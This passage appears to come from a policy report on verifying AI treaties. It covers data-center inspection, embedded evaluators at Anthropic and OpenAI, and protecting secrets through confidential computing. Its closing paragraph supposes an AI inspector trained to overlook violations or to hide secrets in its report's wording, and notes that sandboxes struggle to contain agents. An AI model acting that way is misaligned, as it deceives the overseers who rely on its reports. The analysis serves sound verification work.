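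None of this requires the government to own the chips. A company could keep its large data center where it is, as long as it accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Permanent inspection of private businesses has a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant.

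*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that even after inspectors find the right building, an operator could hide chips in secret rooms or among declared servers, or move them during a visit to an area the inspectors have already checked. A simple building with few exits makes this harder.

Strict isolation can help inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring inference by preventing a model's weights from leaving a data center and then watching that data center closely. An SL5 weight enclave would suit this well, but some SL5 rules conflict with verification proposals, which call for tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices. The SL5 draft bans cameras and requires the machines' signals to be shielded.

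### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 some companies agreed to admit outside examiners without a treaty. On September 12 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator."

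Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release, speak to staff and report incidents. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

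On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it has had a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

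METR looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four credible and is glad that OpenAI has started, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

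A dispute in October raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators could have access to a site and its systems but still not hear about the most important problems.

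Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are a good guide to how a model behaves outside the test. An embedded evaluator can also check whether the company keeps its promises, which doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour.

These arrangements would do little to reassure a rival government. The company invites the evaluators and has considerable control over what they see, and nobody has asked them to search for undeclared sites.

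### Whether inspection helps spies

Inspection can expose an operator's code, data and models, and some proposals would allow a lot of exposure. Under the treaty draft, an operator planning a training run above 10^22 calculations would have to submit all its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could also request checkpoints, which are copies of the model.

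Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan. To reduce them, they would log access to data and forbid inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. Leaks would also matter less if the treaty worked, because it would prohibit the most advanced training runs, whose results are the most valuable to steal. An agreement that let frontier development continue would need much tighter protection.

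Declaring a site's location carries a different risk, since an enemy could use the information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that, despite this risk, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They suggest deterrence and shielding as protection. Operators may want more protection than these offer after the 2026 strikes on data centers.

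Baker and colleagues propose protecting the models themselves by running the inspectors' tests inside confidential computing hardware. This would hide the model from the inspectors and the test questions from those being inspected. The hardware would release only the result, with an attestation that an agreed program had produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

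If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", it reveals at most one bit of information, so copying a terabyte of weights this way would take at least eight trillion tests. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in as few as 256 tests if the inspectors could ask about its individual bits. The program therefore has to restrict what inspectors can ask as well as how much information comes out.

This protection depends on the hardware, and attacks such as TEE.fail have shown that current versions can fail. A country may also distrust chips that a rival's companies designed or built. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides guard together, which could take in a lot of information but release very little. A network tap has access to everything that passes between chips, so both sides would also have to examine its design and make sure it couldn't send that data elsewhere.

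An outside evaluator with employee-like access is another insider for spies to target, and a spy may find it easier to approach a small non-profit than the AI company's own staff. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, while it keeps private any information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Those limits on publication don't protect what an evaluator remembers or keeps on a laptop. Evaluators could work only on the company's machines and go through the same vetting as employees, but a company that can reject people on security grounds could also use that power to exclude its critics.

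An AI system might eventually do the inspecting. It could read a company's code and question its models inside a sealed computer, give a short report, and then be deleted along with everything it had learned. Baker and colleagues think confidentiality would be harder to protect with human testers. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook certain violations or to hide secrets in the wording of its report. Restricting the report to a fixed form with a few permitted answers would reduce the risk of leaked secrets but not of overlooked violations. Scher and Thiergart say AI inspection depends on favourable developments in AI technology. Because the inspector would have access to a rival's most valuable secrets, it would also need a sandbox that reliably contained it, which developers struggled to provide for their own agents in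 2026.
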